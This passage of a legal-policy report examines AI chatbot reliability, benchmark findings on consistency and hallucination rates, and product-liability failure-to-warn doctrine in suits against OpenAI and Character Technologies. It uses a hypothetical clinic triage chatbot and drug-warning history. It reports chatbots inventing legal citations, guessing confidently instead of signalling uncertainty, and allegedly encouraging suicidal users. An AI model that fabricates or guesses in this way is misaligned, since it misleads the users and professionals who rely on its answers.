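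GPT-6.2 Astra gets a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time. As a result, it gets all 16 answers right much more often than the roughly 70% its single-try score would predict if its mistakes were random. A tester who happens to ask one of the few questions it gets wrong will find the problem at once. A patient who doubts the answer and asks again will probably get the same answer. Averaged across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from answers that varied between tries.

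Success on one question poorly predicted success on closely related ones. When one of the top 12 models failed in a group of four related questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Models failed that question in 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three in only 11 of 324 tries combined. A developer that had tested only those three would have had little reason to expect failures on the fourth.

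These figures overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Human volunteers and raters also make mistakes on the questions when working without tools, and the study's raters missed 9% of the final questions they attempted. The study did not measure how consistently people answer when asked the same question again.

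A deployer can also change a model's reliability through its settings. Many models let customers choose how much reasoning to use before answering, and less reasoning is usually faster and cheaper. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort, its strict score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. The score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but hardly changed on visual tasks. A clinic chain that chose the cheaper setting could be using a much less reliable system than the one its supplier tested.

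Evidence about long conversations is thinner. Restrepo and colleagues analyse a deliberately simplified mathematical model of how a chatbot chooses what to write next. It represents each kind of content, such as case facts, sound reasoning or fabrication, as a vector. At each step, it takes a weighted average of the vectors for everything written so far and produces the kind of content that best matches that average. In their example, based on the *Mata* case, the model repeats two facts, produces six pieces of sound legal reasoning and then switches to fabrication without any new input from the user.

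Leaving the lawyer's unsettled question out of the calculation makes the fabrication come sooner, after two pieces of sound reasoning instead of six. The researchers' numbers therefore do not support their explanation that the question caused the switch. The example does show how a system could produce a long run of good answers and then a bad one without any outside cause, but not how often real models, which are far more complicated, behave this way.

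### Guessing, and how it changes between versions

A model that lacks the answer to a question can guess or indicate that it is unsure. The difference matters in a clinic, because a chatbot that indicates it is unsure can pass the patient to a nurse. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, measures how often models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields that include health and law.

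The company reports what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, defines this as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that half of those responses were wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second for factual accuracy, yet the model's hallucination rate at maximum effort was 59%. In October, Artificial Analysis had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate falls to 4% at medium effort, so the effort setting also matters.

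A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model with a high rate can also answer most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore answer about 12% of questions wrongly and decline or only partly answer the other 9%, which means it guesses more often than not when it lacks the right answer.

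A new version of a model can behave very differently from the last. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. The later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the newer model was slightly worse, but Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. A deployer that had carefully checked the older model would have had to repeat the checks for each replacement.

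Published scores can change too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI revised Astra's scores, some around its launch and others afterwards. OpenAI explained that scores vary with the version of the model, the software around it and the individual run. If so, a single percentage in a developer's documentation describes one configuration in one run.

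### Mistakes that people do not expect

People can misjudge where an AI system will fail if they expect it to struggle with the same tasks as a human trainee. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models across 19 categories of question and found that the categories hardest for people tended to be easiest for models. The rank correlation was −0.64, where −1 would be a complete reversal. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models were much weaker at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

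The comparison shows only the order of difficulty, because the people and the models answered different sets of questions, all designed to make models fail. It still suggests a problem with testing AI on cases that would challenge a person. A doctor might give a chatbot a list of rare diseases, see it identify them all, and never check whether it can read a handwritten medicine label.

Some failures are so strange that hardly anyone would think to test for them. In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, and, as Rane recounts, Claude stocked it with tungsten cubes. Other mistakes are easy to miss because they are small. Kelly and colleagues used two AI graders to classify wrong answers. One labeled 40% of them near misses, such as a count that was off by one, and the other labeled 32% that way.

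Good writing makes these mistakes harder to notice. Rane argues that people tend to treat fluent language as a sign of general competence because the two often go together in humans. Restrepo and colleagues add that good answers can create a risk, because a lawyer who finds the first few paragraphs of a brief accurate may stop checking and miss an invented case later on.

### Who could have foreseen the harm?

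Rane combines these observations into a "foreseeability paradox". Ordinary people cannot foresee harmful AI behaviour, because they instinctively expect AI to act as a person would. Developers could foresee much more of it, since they have the models, expertise and computing power to investigate, but they have little incentive to investigate thoroughly or share what they find. Rane therefore proposes that courts presume AI behaves unpredictably unless a developer shows otherwise.

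The claim about ordinary people fits the clinic's patient well, but one of Rane's main examples shows its limits. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Rane writes that the car's software did not account for jaywalking. Outsiders could not know that this car was unprepared for jaywalkers, but every driver knows that people jaywalk, so the developer needed no special insight into AI to test for it.

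People also learn what to expect. Lawyers in the first fabricated-citation cases said they hadn't known that a chatbot could invent a precedent. Since 2024, as Restrepo and colleagues document, the American Bar Association and several state bodies have told lawyers to understand this risk before they use the technology. Patients get no such professional guidance, though a clinic chain can hire someone to read the guidance and test the product.

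Rane's claim about developers needs more qualification. The paper says at one point that developers have an incentive to learn how their models behave, but its abstract says they have the least incentive of anyone to investigate. Both can be true if developers want to know enough to sell a better product but gain little from looking for rare harms or publishing them, which seems to be the case at many companies.

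But the paper also incorrectly states that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no testing of how their models could go wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, safeguards and deception. Google's researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* even though two OpenAI models beat Google's best on the strict score. The story of the tungsten cubes comes from Anthropic's own account of its experiment.

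Companies choose what to test and publish, and their tests may not cover the harms that matter in a particular use. For example, testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon doesn't show a clinic chain whether it will recognize a heart attack in a patient with an aching jaw but no chest pain. OpenAI has published a more relevant test, HealthBench, which contains 5,000 health conversations graded against criteria written by doctors and includes emergency referrals. If 50 of those conversations involved heart attacks without chest pain, a model that handled all 50 correctly could still mishandle up to 6% of such cases.

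Developers also have more reason to fix a weakness when outsiders publish scores for it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the guessing test, argued that tests encourage guessing when they do not penalise wrong answers. At the time, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Within a year, OpenAI had cut its flagship model's hallucination rate from 92% to 51%. The public scores may not have caused the improvement, but they let customers see it. Nobody publicly ranks chatbots for regional clinic chains, so developers face much less competitive pressure to find failures there.

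Rane asks developers to publish analyses that lay out the full scope of a model's behaviour. Even a developer with every incentive to look for harm could not do this fully because, as the rule of three implies, no finite number of tests can establish that scope for every setting. Better incentives would lead to more testing, but someone would still have to decide which settings to test first.

### Kinds of failure are easier to predict

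Developers can make that choice sensibly because, as Anat Lior argued, they can often foresee the kind of failure even if they can't foresee the individual case. Restrepo and colleagues similarly regard invented legal citations as a foreseeable result of how language models work. The repeated court cases are better evidence for this than the paper's simplified mathematics.

The models' mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* also fall into recognisable kinds. About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. In another 8%, a model overlooked a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question, for example by giving the usual answer to an altered riddle. A developer that knew of this pattern might reasonably suspect that the model would have trouble with heart attack patients whose symptoms differ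 from the textbook description.

Developers can also learn from each other's failures. Kelly and colleagues found 122 groups in which at least two models failed. In 83 of them, a single question accounted for at least half of the failures. So when one company's chatbot misses an unusual heart attack, other developers have good reason to check their own.

A prediction as broad as "chatbots sometimes give bad medical advice" is of little use to a clinic chain. A narrower prediction can guide testing, but it does not show how often the weakness will appear with a particular clinic's patients.

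Suppose the chatbot failed 2% of patients who were having a heart attack without chest pain. A general test of 10,000 conversations might include only a handful of these patients and reveal no failures. But 300 independent tests on this group would have a better than 99% chance of revealing at least one. The clinic chain could have asked a cardiologist for a list of unusual symptoms and had its staff write the test conversations in a few weeks.

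This works only for dangers that somebody thinks to put on the list, and only if someone tests the finished chatbot, including the clinic chain's instruction to spare patients needless visits.

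## When does product liability require a warning, and how are courts applying it to AI?

If the clinic's patient sued the developer in an American court for failing to warn of the chatbot's weakness, her lawyers would generally have to prove that:

- the model or the chatbot is a product;
- the developer knew of the danger or should have known of it;
- the developer did not give an adequate warning to the right person;
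- an adequate warning would have prevented her injury.

Strict liability requires a product. Negligence law also covers services, but the patient would have to show that the developer was careless. Lawyers therefore tend to plead both. Tech Justice Law represents people suing AI companies, and its *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes separate failure-to-warn claims in strict liability and negligence.

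### The first cases

The fullest ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after spending months talking to characters on Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play fictional people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including failure to warn.

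At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia would have a case if she could prove them. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeals court tested Conway's reasoning.

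OpenAI faces many more suits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had caused his suicide. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits in San Francisco Superior Court as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431, 2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all twelve as wrongful-death cases, but National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) shows that some plaintiffs are suing over psychological harm to themselves.

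Coordination puts related suits before one judge until trial. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes it as a sign that AI injury claims have grown from isolated complaints into large-scale litigation. The number of claims has grown, but the coordination order did not address whether OpenAI is liable. In October, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in San Francisco. In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

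| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What has happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, federal court, Florida | A chatbot app caused a 14-year-old's suicide | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; settlement in January 2026 |
| JCCP 5431, state court, California | ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts | Judge ordered coordination in February 2026 |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI*, federal court, California | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | In April 2026 the judge refused to make the case wait for a related state suit |
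| *Joshi v. OpenAI*, federal court, Florida | ChatGPT helped a gunman prepare an attack at Florida State University | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suit |

The *Lyons* ruling was also procedural. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the federal court should step aside for the state case. Hagens Berman, a law firm for the plaintiffs, lists the ruling as a denial of OpenAI's motion to dismiss, which could mislead readers.

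### Is a chatbot a product?

The *Restatement of the Law Third*, which many American courts follow, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other items, such as electricity, also count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. A chatbot is harder to classify than most software because its output is language, and courts generally refuse to treat ideas and information as products.

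In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court applying California law held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass. The court added that software that failed to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

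In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court considered a suit by the mother of a murdered man over an algorithm that New Jersey judges used to decide whom to release before trial. The court held that the algorithm was not a product, partly because nobody sold it commercially and partly because it supplied information and recommendations.

Conway took a middle course in *Garcia*. The complaint objected both to what the characters had said about sex and suicide and to the app's design. It alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from design defects like these, but not as far as they arose from ideas or expression within it. She drew on a Florida trial court's ruling that the Lyft app was a product,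 in a suit by someone hit by a driver the app had allegedly distracted.

This line is hard to draw when the harm comes from the words themselves. The clinic's patient was hurt because the chatbot advised her to rest. Her lawyers would say the design was defective because it didn't refer possible heart attacks to a nurse, while the developer would compare the advice to a sentence in a medical book. The aeronautical chart seems a closer comparison, because the chatbot turned one patient's symptoms into a recommendation that her clinic expected her to follow. *Rodgers* favours the developer, although the judges in that case could overrule the tool.

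Courts in California have already disagreed about whether product liability applies to social media platforms. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected strict product liability for harm to young users but let the negligence claims continue. A month later, a federal judge in California ruled that particular functions of the platforms could be products. Neither ruling binds the judge in the OpenAI cases, but if that judge agrees with Kuhl, the families will have to rely on negligence.

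*Garcia* is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, so it can't confirm that courts are extending product law to AI systems, although Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes it as confirmation. The European Union's new product liability directive avoids this dispute because it covers software.

### What the developer knew or could have found out

In most states, strict liability for missing warnings covers only dangers that the maker knew of or could have known of. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court judged what a maker could have known by the best scientific knowledge available when it sold the product. If a maker could have known of a danger by that standard, it can't defend itself against a strict liability claim by arguing that a reasonable company would also have given no warning, though it can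 use that argument in a negligence case.

A developer gains little under either rule by not testing, because the Restatement treats sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. The clinic's patient and the developer would therefore argue about how much testing was reasonable. A few hundred tests on heart attacks without chest pain would probably have exposed the problem, but the developer would reply that it can't run that many for every disease, let alone every question about tenancy law or tax. Because its documentation mentioned triage, though, a jury might well ask why it had not run them for triage. The clinic chain would have a weaker excuse, since it used the chatbot only for triage.

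A company's own research can still count against it. The complaint in *Garcia* alleges that Google employees had raised concerns that people would read too much meaning into a language model's text, and that Google had refused, on safety grounds, to release a chatbot that Character Technologies' two founders had built there. Conway cited such allegations when she ruled that Garcia had adequately pleaded a duty of care. They were even more important to the claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires actual knowledge. It isn't enough that a company should have known of the danger, so Google would have been safer on that claim if its employees had never studied the problem.

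OpenAI's argument in the Florida State University case concerns knowledge about one user. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people on the campus, including Tiru Chabba. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in May 2026, and a survivor of the shooting, Reese Gourley, sued in August (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Florida has also sued, alleging among other things that OpenAI failed to warn users, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

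The widow's complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that Phoenix Ikner, a student it names as the gunman, used ChatGPT for months, and that ChatGPT identified his guns from photographs and explained how to use them. It argues that any thinking person who read all the conversations would have concluded that he was about to hurt people. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends OpenAI on similar grounds, arguing that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in response to questions that showed no obvious murderous intent.

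The complaint uses "warn" to mean two different things. The first is warning the public that ChatGPT can assist violent people. OpenAI's ignorance of Ikner's plans is a weak defence to that claim, because the test in product law is whether a maker could foresee a kind of misuse, and the company could obviously foresee that some users would plan violence. The second is alerting the police to one dangerous user, which resembles the duty the California Supreme Court placed on therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI's ignorance is a much stronger defence to this second claim, unless the conversations were as revealing as Joshi alleges and the company had reason to look at them.

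### Who has to receive the warning

An accurate warning is of little use if it goes to someone who can't act on it. Under the Restatement, a maker may rely on an intermediary to warn users when that is reasonable. Courts consider how serious the danger is, how likely the intermediary is to pass the warning on, and whether the maker could have warned the user directly.

For prescription drugs, the maker normally warns the doctor, whom lawyers call a "learned intermediary", because the doctor can weigh the drug's risks against the patient's condition. The maker must warn patients directly if it has reason to know that no health professional will be in a position to reduce the risk, as in some mass vaccination programmes. The developer of the clinic's model would like a court to treat the clinic chain as a learned intermediary. But the chain used the chatbot to advise patients before any professional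 had seen them, so no one exercised medical judgment. The developer's argument would be much stronger if a nurse had reviewed each conversation.

A related rule covers sophisticated buyers. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about a supplier of raw asbestos, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning its immediate buyer, or by selling to a buyer that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. In either case, the supplier must also reasonably rely on the buyer to warn people further down the supply chain.

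The clinic chain's medical sophistication did not extend to the model. Its doctors knew that heart attacks can occur without chest pain, but they could not have known that the model tended to overlook these cases unless they tested it. As under the EU's Article 53, the developer's statement that it had not validated the model for triage might be enough if it knew nothing more, but not if its testers had recorded the missed heart attacks. The developer could hardly expect the chain to warn others about a danger the chain did not know about.

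The developer could also argue that it supplied only a component. Under the Restatement, a component's maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product's design and that integration created the defect that caused the harm. Otherwise, it need not warn a sophisticated buyer that a sound component is unsuitable for the buyer's special purpose.

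Conway applied these rules to Google in *Garcia*. She said Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app and supplied the specialised computing the app needed to run. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component maker.

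In the clinic case, the patient's claim would depend largely on what caused the error. If the model was already inclined to reassure people with unusual symptoms, she could argue that it was a defective component. If the weakness appeared only after the clinic chain told the chatbot to spare patients needless visits, she would have to show that the developer helped to build the chatbot. This gives developers a reason to limit their involvement in customers' products. Sending engineers to help a hospital may reveal a dangerous flaw, but it also exposes the developer to more legal risk than sending only documentation.

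Some dangers come to light only after a sale. Under the Restatement, a seller must then issue a warning if a reasonable person would do so, which depends on whether:

- the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people who need the warning, and they probably don't know of the risk;
- it can reach them, and they can act on what they learn;
- the risk is great enough to justify the effort.

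A developer that supplies a model through an API has its customers' contact details and can write to them the same day it learns of a problem, whereas a car maker may struggle to find the third owner of an old car. If another hospital had reported a missed heart attack a month before the patient's conversation, the developer would have had little excuse for not telling the clinic chain. If the chain had instead downloaded the model's weights, the developer might not have known that the chain was using the model.

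API models also don't fit well with the concept of a sale. The developer runs the model each time a patient asks a question, and it may have changed the model since the chain signed the contract. The patient's lawyers could argue that the ordinary duty to warn restarts with each new version, so the developer could not rely on what it reasonably believed a year earlier.

### Would anyone have acted on the warning?

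Finally, the patient has to show that an adequate warning would have made a difference. In Florida, as Conway explained in *Garcia*, a plaintiff who did not read the product's warning label or already knew of the risk generally loses a failure-to-warn claim. Character Technologies' founders argued that Garcia should therefore have alleged that she routinely read software warnings or monitored her son's use of technology. But Conway found it enough, at that stage, for Garcia to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of its dangers.

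At trial, Garcia would have had to prove causation. Some states make that easier by presuming that people heed adequate warnings, as New Jersey's highest court did in the asbestos case *Coffman v. Keene* (1993). California has no such general presumption, but in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about an electroconvulsive therapy device, its Supreme Court made causation easier to prove in some medical cases. A patient can show that the doctor would have told her about the risk if the warning had been stronger, and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor would still have recommended it.

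The clinic chain is the party most likely to have acted on a better warning. If it had read that the model underestimated heart attacks without chest pain, it would probably have tested the chatbot or had nurses check its advice. Its managers might willingly testify to this, since it would shift blame to the developer. The developer would argue that if nobody at the chain read the documentation, nobody would have read a better version. That defence is weaker if the complaint is about how the developer delivered the warning, because a separate message to every health-care customer would have been much harder to miss than a line in a technical manual.

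A useful warning for the patient herself is harder to write. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would not have told her that it had just made one. She needed to read that jaw pain and nausea can mean a heart attack and that she should call an ambulance. That was also the right answer to her question, so a chatbot that reliably gave that answer would not have needed the warning.

Two suits against OpenAI resemble her situation. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce the medication keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the allegations are true, both users wanted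 to stay well and might have heeded a clear warning.

Joshi's case has the opposite problem. Her husband was a bystander with no reason to read a warning about ChatGPT, and the gunman, a student, had no reason to obey one. The *Joshi* complaint argues that warnings would have helped users, bystanders, the police and OpenAI notice the danger earlier. It does not explain how a general warning to the public would have led any of them to the gunman.

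### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies' main defence was that the First Amendment barred the suit. Courthouse News reports that the company cited earlier cases in which families had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons. Chatbots have no constitutional rights, but Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech.

Conway then asked whether the chatbot's output was speech at all. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media, which the Constitution protects, but she thought they had not explained how it was similar. She cited a 2024 opinion in which US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to a large language model. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

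She could still find later that it is speech. FIRE calls her analysis cursory, and the criticism has some merit, because a user who reads a chatbot's argument about politics receives ideas much as a pamphlet's reader does. The legal scholar Eric Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope.

The developer may still be liable even if the output is speech. Doctors and lawyers pay damages for negligent advice, which is also speech. The clinic's patient could compare the chatbot's reply to such advice because it concerned her own symptoms, whereas a song addresses the public. Joshi's case is less clear, because the gunman could have found much of the alleged information in a manual. Her lawyers have told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow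 Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, offers internet companies a different defence. It prevents courts from treating them as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a person defamed in a Facebook post generally can't sue Facebook. Conway did not rule on this defence in *Garcia*. OpenAI raised it in its answer to the Raines' suit, and the *Joshi* complaint argues pre-emptively against it, on the grounds that ChatGPT composes its own responses and OpenAI is responsible for developing them.

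The plaintiffs seem to have the stronger argument. Courts deny Section 230 protection to a company that materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In the clinic case, neither the patient nor any website wrote the advice to rest and call in the morning. A developer could argue that its model learned from other people's text, or that the clinic chain's instructions shaped the reply, but the model still produced the advice. Section 230 would be more useful to a developer whose system only quoted someone else's web page accurately.

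### The "empty shell" criticism

In *Doctrinal Collapse in Products Liability* (1990), law professors James Henderson and Aaron Twerski argued that failure-to-warn doctrine was an "empty shell". They accepted that the elements of a warning claim look demanding on paper, but contended that courts could not apply them rigorously.

Each warning added to a manual makes the others easier to overlook, but a jury considering one injury has no good way to measure that effect. A plaintiff who criticises a car's design has to deal with the expense and drawbacks of a different design, while a plaintiff who criticises its manual needs to propose only one more sentence, which costs almost nothing to print. If the court counts only the printing cost, the extra sentence will always seem worthwhile. If the court also presumes that the plaintiff would have heeded the sentence, it has little basis for separating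 strong claims from weak ones.

The criticism applies with some force to general-purpose models. After almost any injury, a lawyer can write a warning that would have described the failure exactly, but no developer could have written every such warning in advance. The warning claim in *Joshi* also illustrates the lack of rigour. It includes no proposed wording for a warning, and parts of it concern delusions and fixation on identifiable individuals, which would fit a stalking case better than a shooting at a university.

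One reply is that courts do reject weak claims. Florida's rule about unread labels is an example, and many states require no warning of obvious dangers. Henderson and Twerski later drafted the Restatement's product liability rules, which cautioned against excessive warnings but kept the failure-to-warn claim. Howard Latin, another law professor, argued in 1994 that the law was too lenient on manufacturers because it was often based on the assumption that people read and follow warnings, when many are distracted, in a hurry or unable to judge the risk.

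Henderson and Twerski's criticism is weakest when a company recorded a danger and withheld it. If the developer's testers had written down that the model missed heart attacks without chest pain, the patient's lawyers could show, without relying on hindsight, what warning the clinic chain should have received and by what date the developer could have sent it. In other cases, judges could require each plaintiff to specify the warning, who should have received it and what that person would have done differently.

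### Why plaintiffs also attack the design

A good warning doesn't always protect a developer from liability. Under the Restatement, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so rather than rely on a warning that would leave a significant risk. For example, a sticker warning about the blade doesn't excuse a company for selling a saw without a guard if it could reasonably have added one.

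Plaintiffs in the AI cases therefore usually plead both theories. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one of the coordinated suits that does so, over the suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin. The Raines also pleaded both. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, their complaint alleges that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to refuse some requests, including ones that would infringe copyright, and could shut down conversations that became too dangerous. If a jury accepted this, the parents would not have to invent a safer design, because OpenAI already had one and used it for other purposes.

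OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. That is useful evidence against a failure-to-warn claim, but it may be less useful against the design claim, since a jury could conclude that after so many warnings the system should have stopped the conversation or involved a person.

Design claims are also difficult because, in many states, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design and show that it would have prevented the harm. If the clinic's patient proposed that the chatbot refer everyone with jaw pain and nausea to a nurse, the developer would ask how many extra nurses the clinics would need. If she proposed retraining the model, the developer could answer that fixing one kind of mistake may introduce others.

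California is more favourable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can show either that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused her injury, in which case the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The second route would suit the clinic's patient better, because it's unclear what an ordinary consumer expects of a medical chatbot.

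A developer could also argue that nobody designed the specific reply that caused the harm, but people decided whether the chatbot would pass doubtful cases to a nurse, and the clinic chain wrote the instruction to spare patients needless visits. If the developer had offered a setting that sent possible heart attacks to staff and the chain had switched it off, the chain might bear most of the blame. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), New York's highest court ruled for a manufacturer that had sold a bus without an optional reversing alarm. The buyer knew about the alarm, understood the risk and could judge better than the manufacturer whether it needed one. The clinic chain would be in the same position only if the developer had told it what the setting was for.

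## What do drugs, implants and cars show about warnings and use limits?

A court deciding whether a better warning would have prevented an injury has to guess how one person would have behaved. For drugs, researchers have measured how thousands of doctors behaved after a warning changed. The history of medical implants shows what a supplier may do when it fears lawsuits over its customers' products. In a recent case about Autopilot, Tesla had told drivers where not to use the system but let them use it there anyway.

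### Approved uses and off-label prescribing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses after reviewing the maker's evidence that it is effective and acceptably safe for them. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other, "off-label" uses, because the FDA does not regulate how doctors practise medicine. It does regulate what companies sell and how they promote it, so a company generally may not advertise an off-label use.

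Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006) that off-label prescribing made up 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in 2001. About 73% of the off-label use had little or no scientific support. Some of the remaining off-label use is good medicine, particularly for children, whom drug makers often leave out of trials.

A drug's official labeling also lists contraindications, the circumstances in which a patient should not take it. For the most serious risks, the FDA requires a boxed warning, printed inside a black border at the top of the prescribing information. Even a boxed warning only discloses a danger, so a doctor can legally prescribe the drug despite the warning, much as the clinic chain could disregard the developer's documentation.

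### Cisapride, a warning that changed little

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, went on sale in the United States in 1993. Researchers tried it for many stomach and bowel disorders, but according to *Systematic review*, a survey of the heart safety of this class of drugs, the evidence supported approval only for night-time heartburn. The drug could also cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, mainly in patients who had certain other illnesses or took certain other medicines, such as the antibiotic erythromycin. In June 1998 the FDA added these illnesses and medicines to the boxed warning as contraindications, and the manufacturer wrote to health professionals about them.

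*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared the year before this action with the year after, using records from two managed-care organisations and one state Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The share of cisapride users who had an illness or took another medicine that made the drug contraindicated fell from 26% to 24% at one organisation, from 30% to 28% at the other, and from 60% to 58% in Medicaid.

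The study had no comparison group, so something other than the warning may explain even this small fall. It also measured the share of users at risk, not their number. If doctors had cut cisapride prescriptions at the same rate for high-risk and low-risk patients, fewer people would have been in danger even though the share stayed the same. But the warning was meant to make doctors choose their patients more carefully, and they hardly did.

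Another study, described in the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, suggests why. Of 131,485 cisapride prescriptions that patients received after warnings began to appear, about 3.4% overlapped with a prescription for a contraindicated drug. This rate is far below Smalley's figures, partly because it counts prescriptions instead of people and leaves out contraindicated illnesses. In half of the overlapping cases, the same doctor had prescribed both drugs, so better communication between doctors would not have helped. In 89% of the overlapping cases, a single pharmacy had dispensed both drugs, so a check at the counter could have caught the error.

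In early 2000, the FDA tried a stronger warning for cisapride. *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort* (Gottlieb, 2000) reported that doctors were told to reserve the drug for the worst cases and to test each patient's heart first. The end of marketing was announced in March. Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting Ban on Cisapride (Propulsid)* cites 80 deaths from heart-rhythm problems known to the FDA by the end of 1999 and another 23 in the following months, though such reports do not prove that the drug caused each death. According to Pink Sheet, a trade publication, Britain suspended the drug's licence because earlier warnings had done little to stop doctors from combining it with contraindicated medicines.

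These doctors had medical training and could face malpractice suits, yet a specific warning about a deadly risk barely changed whom they treated. A warning in a model's documentation will probably not influence a clinic manager any more than that. Unlike cisapride's maker, an AI developer that runs the model on its own computers can have it show a warning, or pass the patient to a nurse, when someone describes an aching jaw. But recognising when to step in is harder than matching two drug names on a list, and the software will sometimes miss a case.

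### Antidepressants, a warning that may have worked too well

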